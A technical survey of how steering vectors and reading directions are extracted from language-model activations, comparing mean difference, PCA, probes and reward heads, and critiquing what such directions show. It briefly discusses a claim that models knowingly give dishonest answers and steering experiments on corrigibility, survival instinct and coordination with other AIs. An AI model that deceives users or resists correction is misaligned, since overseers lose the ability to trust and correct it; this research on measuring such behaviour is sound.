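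Software uses the name PCA for both centred and uncentred forms. EasySteer, a package for steering language models (Xu, Mei and colleagues, 2025), includes two methods. "Center PCA" subtracts the midpoint of each pair and so keeps μ, despite its name. "Diff PCA" applies PCA to difference vectors that all point from negative to positive, so an ordinary PCA routine would remove μ. Without more detail, "PCA on contrastive pairs" could describe either method.

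EasySteer then sets the component's sign so that positive examples score higher on average than negative ones. For a vector v of length one, the gap between those averages is v·μ, where μ is the mean difference. The mean difference therefore determines the component's sign even when it had no influence on its direction. If v is perpendicular to μ, the sign depends on noise and does not indicate whether adding v will strengthen or weaken the behaviour.

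### A worked example

Suppose activations had only two dimensions, with the preference along the first axis and response length along the second. On average, the chosen response is m units further along the preference axis than the rejected one, and the two are equally long, so the mean difference vector is μ = (m, 0). The difference vectors have a variance of 0.25 along the preference axis and 4 along the length axis, and the two components are uncorrelated. The chosen response is therefore much longer than the rejected one in some pairs and much shorter in others.

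| | m = 1 | m = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Centred PCA: variance along preference | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Centred PCA: variance along length | 4 | 4 |
| Direction that centred PCA returns | Length | Length |
| Uncentred PCA: preference, m² + 0.25 | 1.25 | 9.25 |
| Uncentred PCA: length | 4 | 4 |
| Direction that uncentred PCA returns | Length | Preference |
| Mean difference | (1, 0) | (3, 0) |

Centred PCA returns the length direction for every value of m. Uncentred PCA switches from the length direction to the preference direction when m² + 0.25 exceeds 4, which happens when m is above about 1.94.

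At m = 1, PCA misses a direction that separates chosen from rejected responses almost perfectly. If the differences follow a normal distribution, a reading along the preference axis would score the chosen response higher in about 98% of pairs, because the average difference is two standard deviations above zero. A reading along the length axis would do so in only half. PCA picks the length axis anyway because it ranks directions by variance, and a small, consistent difference contributes little variance. Using labels to set the sign doesn't help, since the length axis predicts the preference no better than chance with either sign.

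The mean difference points along the preference axis in both columns, but only because length averages out. In real preference data, chosen responses are often longer on average. If μ = (3, 2) to reflect this, the mean difference points 34° away from the preference axis, towards length. The first component of uncentred PCA, computed from the matrix with rows (9.25, 6) and (6, 8), lies 42° away. Centred PCA still returns the length axis, 90° away. The mean difference is the closest of the three, but it still mixes length with preference, and adding more pairs of the same kind wouldn't fix that.

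A linear classifier can do better in this example because it gives less weight to directions with high variance. Fisher's discriminant here amounts to dividing each component of μ by the variance along its axis, which gives (3/0.25, 2/4) = (12, 0.5), only about 2° from the preference axis. This works because the chosen response is quite often the shorter one. If nearly every chosen response were longer by the same amount, with a variance of only 0.01, the same rule would give (12, 200), which points almost entirely along the length axis.

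### Im and Li's comparison

Im and Li prove that the mean difference is the optimal steering vector in a particular sense. They look for the fixed vector v that, when added to a rejected activation, brings it as close as possible on average to the chosen activation from the same pair. Closeness means squared distance, and with E for the average over pairs, the quantity to minimise is

E‖h_chosen − h_rejected − v‖² = E‖d − μ‖² + ‖μ − v‖²

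The right-hand side comes from writing d − v as (d − μ) + (μ − v) and expanding the square. Only the last term depends on v, and it is zero when v = μ.

The theorem holds for any set of pairs with finite averages, but it only restates the familiar fact that the mean is the best constant guess under squared error. Distance in activation space treats the preference and its confounds alike. In the example with μ = (3, 2), a vector that shifted only the preference, (3, 0), would score 4 worse than the mean difference because it leaves out the shift toward longer responses. The theorem is also about activations, not the text the model then writes.

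Im and Li therefore tested the methods on Llama-2-7B-Chat with seven datasets of two-option questions, each about a behaviour such as corrigibility (willingness to accept correction from people). Each pair contained the same question twice, once followed by the letter of the answer that shows the behaviour and once by the letter of the opposite answer. They always steered at layer 13 and used validation questions to choose the steering strength. The table gives the percentage of test questions on which the model picked the answer that shows the behaviour. A good vector should raise this percentage when added and lower it when subtracted.

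| Behaviour | Mean difference, added | Mean difference, subtracted | PCA, added | PCA, subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrigibility | 90 | 16 | 68 | 48 |
| Refusal | 90 | 20 | 64 | 64 |
| Self-awareness | 80 | 12 | 32 | 36 |
| Coordination with other AIs | 74 | 10 | 48 | 18 |
| Wealth seeking | 62 | 28 | 56 | 48 |

Adding the PCA vector had the same effect on refusal as subtracting it. For self-awareness, adding it produced slightly less of the behaviour than subtracting it. Im and Li also plotted the activations for corrigibility and found that the positive and negative examples differed along a direction nearly perpendicular to the PCA vector, as we would expect if centring had removed μ. They attribute the failure to a difference between the direction of most variance and the direction of the behaviour.

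Im and Li present this PCA as the method of Zou and colleagues, but it differs slightly from the published method, LAT. Im and Li's difference vectors all point from negative to positive, whereas LAT reverses every second difference for behaviours and pairs texts at random for concepts. In Im and Li's idealised case, where every pair differs by the same vector, reversing half of the pairs would give PCA that vector and its negative, and PCA would return the right direction exactly. Their results are therefore evidence against centred PCA, which people do use, but much weaker evidence against LAT.

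Reversing half of the pairs might not have been enough here, though. If the desired answer is A in some questions and B in others, the contrast between the letters varies greatly from pair to pair but averages out, as length does in the worked example. Uncentred PCA would then find corrigibility only if corrigibility moved the activation further than changing an A to a B did, which is far from certain at the token of the answer letter.

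The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of a vector's direction from the effect of its length. Im and Li scaled the PCA vectors to length one, left the mean difference at its natural length, and chose the multiplier for both from the same range, 0.5 to 3. A PCA vector could therefore move the activation by at most three units. If the mean difference was much longer than one unit, it moved the activation much further at the same multiplier. This could explain part of PCA's weak effect, but not the perpendicular direction in the plot.

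The mean difference was closest in squared distance, but it wasn't always the best vector for steering. Im and Li also had GPT-4 rate free-form answers on a ten-point scale, and compared the ratings after adding each vector with the ratings after subtracting it. For corrigibility, the gap was 2.28 points for the mean difference, −0.16 for PCA and 7.58 for a vector from a linear classifier. The classifier's vector also had the largest gap for survival instinct and wealth seeking.

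On multiple-choice questions where the unsteered model already favoured the corrigible answer, adding the mean difference lowered the probability of that answer by 44 percentage points on average, while adding the PCA vector lowered it by about one point. Im and Li explain that the method's objective is to move negative examples to positive ones, and does not cover what happens to examples that are already positive. They see this as a reason to be cautious about identifying a behaviour with a single direction.

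### A case where PCA did better

Xu and colleagues compared the methods on TruthfulQA with vectors from truthful and false answers, and PCA did not always lose.

| Model and test | No steering | Mean difference | PCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, multiple choice | 50.55% | 56.79% | 62.67% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, free answers | 43.45% | 45.90% | 45.29% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, multiple choice | 55.08% | 60.10% | 59.24% |
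| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, free answers | 27.17% | 30.11% | 28.52% |

PCA led by almost six points on multiple choice with the Llama model and trailed slightly on the other three tests. EasySteer offers both centred and uncentred PCA, but the results give a single figure for PCA, so they can't show whether keeping μ made the difference. If the PCA was uncentred, truthfulness may have been the largest difference between the answers. If it was centred, the pairs may have varied in how blatantly false the wrong answer was, and PCA may have found truthfulness through that variation.

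In such cases, the cosine between the first component and the mean difference would help show what PCA had found, and it takes almost no compute. A value near 1 or −1 would mean that PCA had found the shift the pairs share, including any confounds, so any advantage over the mean difference would have to come from steering strength. A value near 0 would mean that chosen and rejected responses do not consistently differ along the component. If steering with such a component still made answers more truthful, the explanation would have to come from how the model responds to it, because the labels would give no reason to call it truthfulness.

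## Naming the components: Decomposed Reward Models

Linear Artificial Tomography keeps only the first component that PCA returns. In Decomposed Reward Models, Luo and colleagues use many components and treat them as separate human values, such as safety or humour. If their reading is right, PCA can recover the values behind people's choices from ordinary preference pairs, even though the pairs are labelled only "chosen" and "rejected". They name the components afterwards by checking which one scores best on a test set built around each value.

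### From 550,000 pairs to 100 reward heads

Luo and colleagues use about 550,000 preference pairs from a public mixture that includes HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback. They run both responses in each pair through a fixed model, the feature extractor, and record the activation just before the output. They subtract the rejected activation from the chosen one and apply PCA to the differences. Each component w then serves as a reward head in place of a trained final layer, scoring a response with activation h as w·h. PCA doesn't determine a component's sign, so −w also serves as a head. The experiments mostly use the first 50 components and their negatives, 100 heads in all.

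Two of the three extractors, Gemma-2B-RM and Llama3-8B-RM, are reward models, so developers had already trained them to separate preferred from rejected responses. Their training data may have included these same pairs, since a public model card by Ray2333, *Gemma-2B-rewardmodel-baseline*, describes a reward model of this type trained on the same mixture. The third extractor, gemma-2-9b-it, is an ordinary chat model, so its results are better evidence of what a language model represents without reward training.

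The PCA uses scikit-learn's default settings, which centre the data, so the heads describe how pairs vary around the average preference.

To serve a new user, the method weights the heads using a few pairs that the user has labelled. Head i receives the weight

k_i = exp(−L_i) / Σ_j exp(−L_j)

where L_i is the average of −log σ(w_i·d) over the user's difference vectors d. A head that agrees with the user's choices has a low loss L_i and gets more weight, though the differences are mild: a head with a loss of 0.3 gets 1.8 times the weight of one with a loss of 0.9. The user's reward is the weighted sum of the heads' scores. The weighting scheme comes from Lee, Williams and colleagues (2024), in *Inference-Time Alignment via Hypothesis Reweighting*, who applied it to 100 trained heads.

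Each component w is included along with its negative, −w. Since σ(x)/σ(−x) = e^x, the weights of w and −w have the ratio e^(w·m), where m is the average of the user's difference vectors. Their scores partly cancel, leaving a net weight on w proportional to tanh(w·m/2), which is close to w·m/2 when the readings are small. Adapting to a user with five pairs is therefore close to taking the mean difference of those pairs and projecting it onto the space spanned by the 50 components.

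### The evidence for the labels

Luo and colleagues tested the heads on RewardBench, a reward-model benchmark covering chat, safety and reasoning, and on five categories from the Reasonable Preference Reversal (RPR) test set. For each category, they reported the highest accuracy among the top 100 heads and compared it with that of a single head trained on the same 550,000 pairs.

| RPR category | Gemma-2B: best of 100 | Gemma-2B: trained head | Llama3-8B: best of 100 | Llama3-8B: trained head |
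|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humour | 0.964 (head 9) | 0.690 | 0.952 (heads 7 and 37) | 0.893 |
| User-friendliness | 0.798 (heads 9 and 26) | 0.506 | 0.899 (head 10) | 0.719 |
| Creative language | 0.885 (head 12) | 0.817 | 0.981 (head 37) | 0.875 |
| Storytelling | 0.825 (head 12) | 0.662 | 0.912 (head 5) | 0.838 |
| Scientific rigour | 0.881 (head 34) | 0.881 | 0.964 (head 0) | 0.940 |

The most striking case is humour with the Gemma model, where head 9 scores 0.964 and the trained head scores only 0.690. Luo and colleagues conclude that the heads capture diverse preferences and are interpretable, and that some correspond to particular attributes.

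The table makes the names doubtful. In the Gemma model, head 9 is the best head for humour and ties for best on user-friendliness, while head 12 is the best for both storytelling and linguistic creativity. One could call head 9 "humour", "user-friendliness" or "informal tone", and these scores don't favour any of the three names. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that they did not examine each head by hand to identify its attribute, because there are thousands, and they suggest automated methods for future work.

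They also note that head 0, the direction of greatest variance, has the best overall accuracy in both models, and take this as support for a link between PCA and preference learning. On RewardBench with the Gemma model, it scores 0.735, compared with 0.733 for the trained head. The training of the two reward models offers a simpler explanation. It makes the reward vary a great deal from pair to pair, with a large lead for the chosen response in some pairs and a small or negative one in others, so the reward direction could have the greatest variance even after centring.

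### The best of a hundred heads

Choosing the best of 100 heads on the same pairs that measure its accuracy inflates the score. The humour figures fit a subset of 84 pairs, of which head 9 got 81 right and the trained head 58. Suppose every head were merely guessing, with a true accuracy of 0.5. A head's score on 84 pairs would then have a standard deviation of √(0.25/84) ≈ 0.055. The best of 100 independent guessers lies about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean on average, so its expected score is

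0.5 + 2.5 × 0.055 ≈ 0.64

Using 50 components and their negatives instead of 100 independent heads gives almost the same figure. Picking the best of many heads that guess at random would therefore make a useless head look moderately good, but it can't explain a score of 0.964, so head 9 almost certainly separates these pairs.

But a head scores every pair along the same direction, while random guesses are independent from pair to pair. If the humorous responses all differ from their rivals in a similar way, a head will get most of the pairs right if it happens to point that way and most of them wrong if it points the opposite way. If all 84 difference vectors were identical, every head would have an accuracy of either 0 or 1, and the best of 100 random heads would be perfect.

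In a milder and more realistic case, the average difference in the humour pairs is half as long as the typical deviation from it, and the deviations spread evenly over many dimensions. A typical random head would then have an average reading half a standard deviation from zero, which gives an accuracy of about 0.69 or 0.31, depending on the sign. The best of 100 random heads would have an average reading about 1.25 standard deviations above zero, which gives an accuracy of 0.89. A random direction, labelled only after it was scored, could therefore look like a fairly good detector of humour.

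Trained heads do vary this widely. Lee and colleagues attached 100 heads to a Gemma-2B reward model, trained them on UltraFeedback and tested them on 21 subsets of RewardBench. The gap in accuracy between the best and worst heads averaged 0.73. On the subset about refusing offensive requests, the gap was 1.00, so one head got every pair right and another got none.

Lee and colleagues also report the accuracy of the best single head, which they call an "oracle" and mark as an upper bound because finding that head requires the test labels. For one 2B model, the oracle scored 91.8% on RewardBench, compared with 89.7% for heads weighted using ten labelled examples per dataset and 87.1% for equally weighted heads. The 0.964 figure for humour is also an oracle score.

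The fairer comparison for head 9 would therefore be the best of 100 random heads on the same 84 pairs, repeated over many draws. Luo and colleagues don't report it. If random draws usually reached 0.95, the label would mean very little, but if they stayed near 0.75, the component would stand out. Choosing the head on half of the pairs and measuring its accuracy on the other half would also correct for selection, but it would not show whether the head detects humour.

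### What a humour pair contains

That depends on what else differs in the test pairs. In *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024) built the RPR set to test whether reward models use context. They gave GPT-4 Turbo a prompt and had it choose two criteria and write two responses, each meant to be better under a different criterion. For an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza, one criterion is the use of verified facts about nutrition and history, and the other is coverage of the effect on the food industry. The criteria belong to 40 categories, such as humour and scientific rigour, and GPT-4 also wrote the list of categories.

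Each pair is used twice, once under each of two criteria, and the winning response switches between them. A model that doesn't see the criterion therefore can't do better than chance over the whole set, and the nine models that Pitis and colleagues tested this way scored between 0.49 and 0.52. Within the humour category, though, the winner is always the response written to be humorous, so a model that consistently favours such responses can score high without seeing the criterion.

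The losing response was written for some other criterion, and GPT-4 was instructed to avoid direct opposites. So the pairs compare an entertaining answer with one that is, for instance, practical or technically accurate, rather than with the same answer minus the joke. GPT-4 was also instructed to add other differences so that the two responses would seem to come from different models. A direction for informality, vividness or a lack of technical detail could separate many of these pairs. In a small check, people who saw the criteria agreed with 97% of the labels, so the humorous responses are probably funnier, but they probably differ in other ways too.

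A more direct test of the name would compare two versions of one answer, with and without jokes, that match in formality, length and technical content. Another would compare serious answers in an informal tone with dry jokes. If head 9 scored the serious answers higher, "informality" would be the better name.

### Random heads with the same five pairs

Luo and colleagues did include random heads in a different experiment, which tested adaptation to new users. Each RPR category stood in for a user, and they used five preference pairs from that category to weight the heads. The table gives the accuracy averaged over 20 selections of five pairs. They did not adapt the trained single head.

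| Heads | Gemma-2B: all five categories | Gemma-2B: humour | Llama3-8B: all five categories | Llama3-8B: humour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One trained head | 0.714 | 0.690 | 0.844 | 0.905 |
| 100 trained heads | 0.721 | 0.690 | 0.832 | 0.881 |
| 100 random heads, uniform | 0.848 | 0.907 | 0.823 | 0.906 |
| 100 random heads, Gaussian | 0.771 | 0.817 | 0.875 | 0.919 |
| PCA heads | 0.900 | 0.975 | 0.931 | 0.991 |

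With the Gemma model, uniform random heads gain 0.134 over the single trained head, and PCA heads gain 0.186. Five labelled pairs and a set of arbitrary directions are therefore enough for nearly three quarters of the improvement, without PCA. The two methods tie at 0.907 on scientific rigour. PCA has a clearer advantage with Llama, where uniform random heads do worse than the single trained head and Gaussian ones gain 0.031, compared with 0.087 for PCA.

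The best evidence for PCA comes from the chat model. With gemma-2-9b-it as the extractor, PCA heads score 0.796 over the five categories, compared with 0.746 for the trained head and 0.630 for uniform random heads. For humour, the scores are 0.905, 0.798 and 0.744. Luo and colleagues write that PCA beats the trained head by 7.8% on RewardBench and 26% on RPR, but those percentages match PCA's margins over random heads in their own results. PCA beats the trained head by about 9% on RewardBench and 7% on RPR.

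The 100 trained heads are a weak baseline. Their accuracy was the same to three decimal places across the 20 choices of adaptation pairs, which suggests that the heads had become nearly identical. Lee and colleagues warn that any weighting of such heads gives the same result, but their own trained heads differed widely.

The random heads are a better baseline, but not an ideal one. In a space with thousands of dimensions, uniform and Gaussian random vectors should behave almost identically if both distributions are centred on zero, yet their scores with the Gemma model differ by 0.077. The particular heads drawn may explain the difference, since the reported standard deviations cover only variation from the choice of adaptation pairs. The uniform weights may also not have been centred on zero, which would make the uniform heads resemble one another.

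PCA may also have had an advantage because it included the negative of each head. With equal weights, each head and its negative cancel, so only the user's choices determine the final direction. A hundred random heads without negatives have a small but nonzero average, and this arbitrary direction stays in the weighted sum whatever the user prefers. A stricter control would use 50 random heads and their negatives, and repeat the experiment with many random draws.

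Even if PCA clearly did better in this experiment, that would not support the names given to individual components. If the weighting roughly projects the user's mean difference onto the space of the 50 components, rotating the axes within that space would leave the result almost unchanged. The rotated heads would adapt to a taste for humour equally well, even if none of them resembled head 9. The adaptation results are evidence that the first 50 components together retain much of what distinguishes these categories, and more than 100 random directions do.

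### Perpendicular components and overlapping values

PCA also requires its components to be perpendicular, and there is no reason why human values should be. Luo and colleagues found that the weights given to the heads for storytelling correlated at about 0.87 with those for humour and for linguistic creativity. They take this as a sign that some categories are partly redundant. If so, the directions for storytelling and humour would lie close together, and two perpendicular components couldn't represent them separately.

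Suppose humour and storytelling had directions 60° apart, and preference pairs varied independently and equally along each. The first PCA component would be the direction halfway between them, meaning "more humorous and a better story". The second would be perpendicular to it, meaning "more humorous but a worse story". The first component would score well on tests of both values because it would lie only 30° from each. Head 12, which scores highest on both storytelling and linguistic creativity, may be an example of this.

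PCA recovers the two directions only when they are perpendicular and the pairs vary more along one than the other. If they were perpendicular but the pairs varied equally along both, PCA could return any rotation of them.

Luo and colleagues note that any human preference can be written as a combination of the components. This is true of every preference that is linear in the activations, but it would also be true with any other complete set of perpendicular axes, including a random one, so it doesn't show that the individual axes are meaningful.

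### Does preference learning lead to PCA?

Luo and colleagues also give a mathematical reason to look for preferences among the principal components. A reward head trained in the usual way maximises the average of log σ(w·d). They assume that the difference vectors are centred, add a penalty λ‖w‖² on the length of w, and approximate the gradient for small readings. Setting it to zero gives

Σw = (2λ/c)w

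where Σ is the covariance matrix of the differences and c is a constant from the approximation. This is the equation for an eigenvector of Σ, and the principal components are the eigenvectors of Σ.

The argument doesn't specify the value of c, but the conclusion depends on its sign. For small u, 1 − σ(u) ≈ 1/2 − u/4, so c = −1/4 and the equation becomes Σw = −8λw. The eigenvalues of a covariance matrix are variances, which can't be negative, so with λ > 0 the only solution is w = 0.

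The objective shows why. For small u,

log σ(u) ≈ −log 2 + u/2 − u²/8

Averaged over centred data, the middle term vanishes and leaves −log 2 − wᵀΣw/8. Among unit-length w, this is highest along the direction of least variance and lowest along the first principal component. For example, the average of log σ is −0.69 when all readings are zero, −0.81 when half are +1 and half are −1, and −1.13 when half are +2 and half are −2. A confident mistake lowers the average more than an equally confident success raises it, and any head's readings average zero on centred data, so a larger spread lowers the average.

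A preference can be learned from the differences only if they keep their mean μ. Without centring, the approximate objective with the penalty is

−log 2 + w·μ/2 − wᵀSw/8 − λ‖w‖²

where S is the average of ddᵀ, the second-moment matrix. Setting the gradient to zero gives

w = 2(S + 8λI)⁻¹μ

The vector w points along an eigenvector of S only if μ does, which is generally not true. It points along the mean difference when the penalty λ is very large and along Fisher's discriminant when λ is very small. In the earlier example with preference and length, where μ = (3, 2), w therefore stays closer to the preference axis than either form of PCA for any value of λ.

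Luo and colleagues say that the derivation doesn't establish a direct equivalence and that the relationship is "approximate rather than exact", because PCA maximises variance without labels while preference learning uses them. The signs in the derivation show a larger problem. On centred data, optimising the objective leads away from the directions that PCA ranks first. The derivation therefore gives no reason to expect a high-variance component to be a preference, so evidence for that has to come from experiments on each model.

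*Uncovering Latent Human Wellbeing in Language Model Embeddings* (Freire, Tan and colleagues, 2024), which Luo and colleagues cite as a precursor, looked for a concept chosen in advance, human wellbeing. It applied PCA to embeddings of everyday scenarios that crowdworkers had ranked by pleasantness, such as eating a sour apple and eating a laundry detergent pod. When the experiment used a single component, it needed the labels only to choose that component's sign and a threshold. The first component of an OpenAI model's embeddings picked the more pleasant scenario in 73.9% of pairs, close to the 74.6% of BERT-large, an older language model fine-tuned on the whole training set.

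This is a better basis for a name than the best of 100 heads, because Freire and colleagues always tested the first component, and the concept came from the dataset's design. However, they tried several models and prompts, and the 73.9% comes from one of the strongest combinations. They also acknowledge that choosing a dataset built to isolate pleasantness is a form of supervision.

But the first component wasn't reliable across models. When the classifier used only that component, a larger DeBERTa model could do worse than a smaller one. With 300 components, larger models in a family always did at least as well as smaller ones, and the best accuracy was 81.8%. Much of the information about pleasantness therefore lay outside the direction of greatest variance, even in data chosen to vary in pleasantness.

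## When a correlation justifies speaking of a concept

Head 9 in the Gemma reward model scores the humorous response higher in 96% of the test pairs, and one component of an OpenAI model's embeddings identifies the more pleasant scenario in 74%. These accuracies establish only decoding, which means that the reading v·h predicts the label in these pairs. The conclusion that one model has a concept of humour and the other a concept of wellbeing also depends on robust decoding, which means that the reading would still predict the label without the confounds, and on use, which means that the model uses v when it writes. Zou and colleagues sort the further evidence one might collect into kinds, two of which they borrow from lesion studies in neuroscience and rescue experiments in genetics.

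| Kind of evidence | What the researcher does | What a positive result supports |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation | Predicts the label from the reading, on familiar and on new data | The reading and the concept go together |
| Manipulation | Strengthens or suppresses the activity along v and compares with a baseline | The activity affects the output |
| Termination | Removes the activity and measures what the model can no longer do | The activity is necessary |
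| Recovery | Removes the concept completely, then restores only this activity | The activity is sufficient |

Zou and colleagues state that reading techniques such as LAT provide evidence only of correlation, but their own conclusions sometimes go further. LAT readings picked the true answer on TruthfulQA more often than the models' own answer probabilities did. Zou and colleagues infer that the low standard scores are largely due to dishonesty, with the model knowingly departing from its internal concept of truth. But the same gap would appear if the activations carried information about truth that the model did not use when choosing an answer, in which case it would not be departing from the truth knowingly.

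### Probes that learn the task themselves

Researchers who trained probes to find grammar in language models faced these problems years before steering vectors became popular. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, asked whether an accurate probe shows something about the model or has only learned the task. They randomly assigned each word in the vocabulary one of 45 tags, so that "cat", for instance, might always be tag 17. Knowing grammar doesn't help with this control task, so the probe has to recognise each word and memorise its tag.

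A probe with one hidden layer, trained on the early language model ELMo, scored 97.3% on real parts of speech and 92.8% on the random tags. A linear probe scored 97.2% and 71.2%. Hewitt and Liang call the gap between a probe's two scores its selectivity, which was 4.5 points for the first probe and 26.0 for the linear one. The two probes are almost equally accurate on the real task, but the first probe's accuracy is much weaker evidence about ELMo.

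Selectivity is only a rough guide. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the best model for a control task is a pure memoriser, which makes the task unlike natural language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on a control task drops substantially when the probe is applied to a model with random weights, so this accuracy depends on the representation as well as the probe.

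A steering vector is linear, which limits memorisation, but researchers often compute it from fewer pairs than the activation has dimensions. Suppose 400 difference vectors scatter evenly over 4,096 dimensions and share no signal. Because each vector is included in the mean difference, its projection onto that mean falls about √(4096/400) = 3.2 standard deviations on the correct side of zero. The mean difference would therefore classify 99.9% of these pairs correctly, but do no better than chance on new ones. Real activations scatter less evenly, which weakens the effect, but only accuracy on held-out pairs is informative.

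Testing on held-out pairs doesn't rule out confounds, because the new pairs usually contain the same ones. A better control keeps the confound and randomises everything else. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict success or failure from hidden states at different positions in a chain of thought. A probe could do this by detecting the position and predicting its usual success rate. The control therefore shuffled the labels among states at the same position, which preserved each position's success rate. All 50 probes beat their controls, by an average AUROC margin of 0.284 with a Llama model and 0.263 with a Qwen model, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. Position therefore can't explain the probes' success, although another confound might.

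### Information that the model carries but doesn't use

A probe may also detect information that is present in a model's activations but doesn't affect what the model does next. To test for this, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, trained a linear classifier to detect a grammatical property, deleted the directions it used from the activations, and repeated this until no new classifier did better than guessing the most common label. They then measured how well the language model BERT predicted words from the altered activations. Before the deletions, it had predicted about 94% of them correctly.

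| Property | Probe accuracy | Word prediction after removing the property | After removing as many random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| Named entities | 93.5% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Part of speech, coarse | 92.3% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Part of speech, fine | 89.5% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Grammatical dependency | 76.0% | 7.1% | 12.3% |

Elazar and colleagues found that probes could easily detect the start of a phrase in BERT's representations, but deleting that information did not reduce BERT's accuracy at predicting words. Dependency relations were the hardest to detect, and deleting them reduced accuracy severely, though deleting the same number of random directions was nearly as harmful. Across the six properties studied, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the damage from deletion. In these tests BERT could see the word it had to predict.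 When the word was hidden, deleting phrase boundaries did lower accuracy by about a point, and Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may process them in earlier layers. A finding that a model ignores some information therefore holds only for the layer and task tested.

They also ran a recovery test, in which they gave the model the correct labels back and retrained the later layers. This restored word prediction accuracy to 92.7% for fine parts of speech but only to 73.8% for dependency labels, so deleting the dependency information had evidently removed other information too.

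*Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) shows why removing one direction, as many studies do, isn't enough to remove the information. Suppose a model stores the same yes-or-no value y twice, as h = (y, y), and the probe reads the first copy. Deleting that coordinate leaves (0, y). The old probe now fails, but a new one can read y from the second copy without loss. The model's performance collapses if it relied on the first copy and stays the same if it relied on the second, but y is still present in both cases.

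Jiang found this pattern in small models trained on formal tasks, such as tracking whether a string contains an odd number of ones. Probes refitted after the deletion recovered their accuracy. On two of the tasks, deleting one direction reduced performance by at most 4.9%, which on its own would suggest that the models didn't need the information. But deleting directions repeatedly, as Elazar and colleagues did, removed between 78% and 98% of the models' above-chance accuracy in nine of ten cases, while deleting equally many random directions removed under 4%. In one trained model, no linear probe could still read the answer, but the model solved the task anyway, perhaps because the information survived in a nonlinear form. So even chance-level probe accuracy doesn't prove that a model lacks a concept.

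### The most prominent feature

Probes at least learn from labels, unlike PCA and the methods examined in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023). Those methods try to find what a model knows without being told which answers are true. The researchers appended "positive" to one copy of each film review and "negative" to another, recorded the activations, subtracted each group's average, and applied PCA to the differences within pairs. Subtracting the averages removes the constant difference between the two words, but the difference between true and false remains because its sign changes from one review to the next.

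With ordinary prompts, the first component separated favourable from unfavourable reviews well. When Farquhar and colleagues ended each prompt with either "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random, the component separated the two words almost perfectly and classified the reviews at chance. A classifier trained with labels could still recover the sentiment, so the model still encoded it, but less prominently than the random word.

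This result is worrying for preference pairs because it shows that PCA can pick up a feature even when it is held constant within every pair. Both texts in a pair ended with the same random word. If the word had simply added its own pattern to the activation, subtraction would have cancelled nearly all of it, so the word must have changed how the activation represented "positive" and "negative".

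In a more natural version, the prompt mentioned that a character called Alice thought the review was positive or negative, and PCA found a component that seemed to track Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. Farquhar and colleagues point out that the component might only track whether the appended word matched the word in the sentence about Alice, which would produce the same readings.

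They also prove a general result about contrast-consistent search, a method that looks for a probe whose probabilities for a statement and its negation add up to one, while avoiding answers near 50%. For any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it contains the letter z, a probe can output 1 for the "yes" version and 0 for the "no" version when the property holds, and the reverse when it doesn't. This probe is useless, but it satisfies the method perfectly because its probabilities always add up to one and are never uncertain. Consistency therefore can't be the reason for calling the result knowledge, although the proof doesn't show that training would find such a probe. Similarly, large variance along a direction can't be the reason for calling it a preference.

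### Concepts that vary together

In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) varied a confound's strength to test when it spoils the direction. They generated about 380,000 sentences from a grammar that set each one's voice, tense, sentiment and subject area. This let them control how often any two of these properties occurred together, for example by giving most scientific sentences a positive tone. They kept the language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, fixed and changed only the data used to train the probes and sparse autoencoders, so any decline was due to that data and not to a concept missing from the model.

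Probes did best, staying accurate until the correlation reached about 0.5. Beyond that, most methods, including supervised ones, increasingly mixed the two concepts. An exception was a type of autoencoder trained on differences between paired texts, which stayed accurate until the two concepts were perfectly correlated. A few counterexamples are enough in principle to separate two concepts, but most methods needed many more.

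Being a list had a correlation of 0.31 with being chosen in the earlier preference data, among pairs where only one response was a list. That is below 0.5, the level at which probes deteriorated, but real responses differ in many more ways than these four-concept sentences, so 0.5 isn't a safe limit for them.

Features that tracked a concept well didn't necessarily give selective control over it either. Most autoencoder features responded to a single concept, yet when Mueller and colleagues steered with them, the combined effect on unrelated concepts was typically about three or four times the effect on the intended one. This happened even when the training data had almost no correlations.

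### The causal ladder

In *Position*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) give a general account of why these steps fail. They use the computer scientist Judea Pearl's hierarchy, whose three rungs are association, intervention and counterfactuals, and in which evidence from one rung doesn't justify a claim on the next. For example, if a reading of a layer's activations predicts when a model refuses, refusal is decodable from that layer. If changing the activation changes how often the model refuses, the activation influences refusal under the tested conditions. A counterfactual claim is about a particular case, for example that with a different activation, the model would have refused a prompt that got past its safeguards.

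PCA belongs on the lowest rung, along with probes, because it only summarises activations that the researcher has recorded. For steering, Joshi and colleagues discuss a vector that reliably makes a model more polite or more likely to refuse. This is evidence from an intervention, and it shows that the vector can control the behaviour. They take the claim that the model *represents* politeness to mean that the vector corresponds to a variable the model itself uses to compute its answer. The vector might instead combine several concepts, be one of many vectors with the same effect, or exploit a shortcut that ordinary prompts never activate.

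Before we say that a steering vector encodes a concept, we should have evidence that it is stable and reusable. It should transfer to other kinds of data and have specific effects. Ideally, interventions on it would also combine with the model's other computations as a causal model of the task predicts.

The name given to a direction needs a similar test. A direction that separates honest from dishonest answers may separate formal from informal ones equally well if the two properties coincide in the pairs. Joshi and colleagues therefore treat a label as describing a direction together with the contrast set that produced it. The evidence supports only the label "honesty, as contrasted in these 300 pairs" until a second set of pairs separates honesty from formality.

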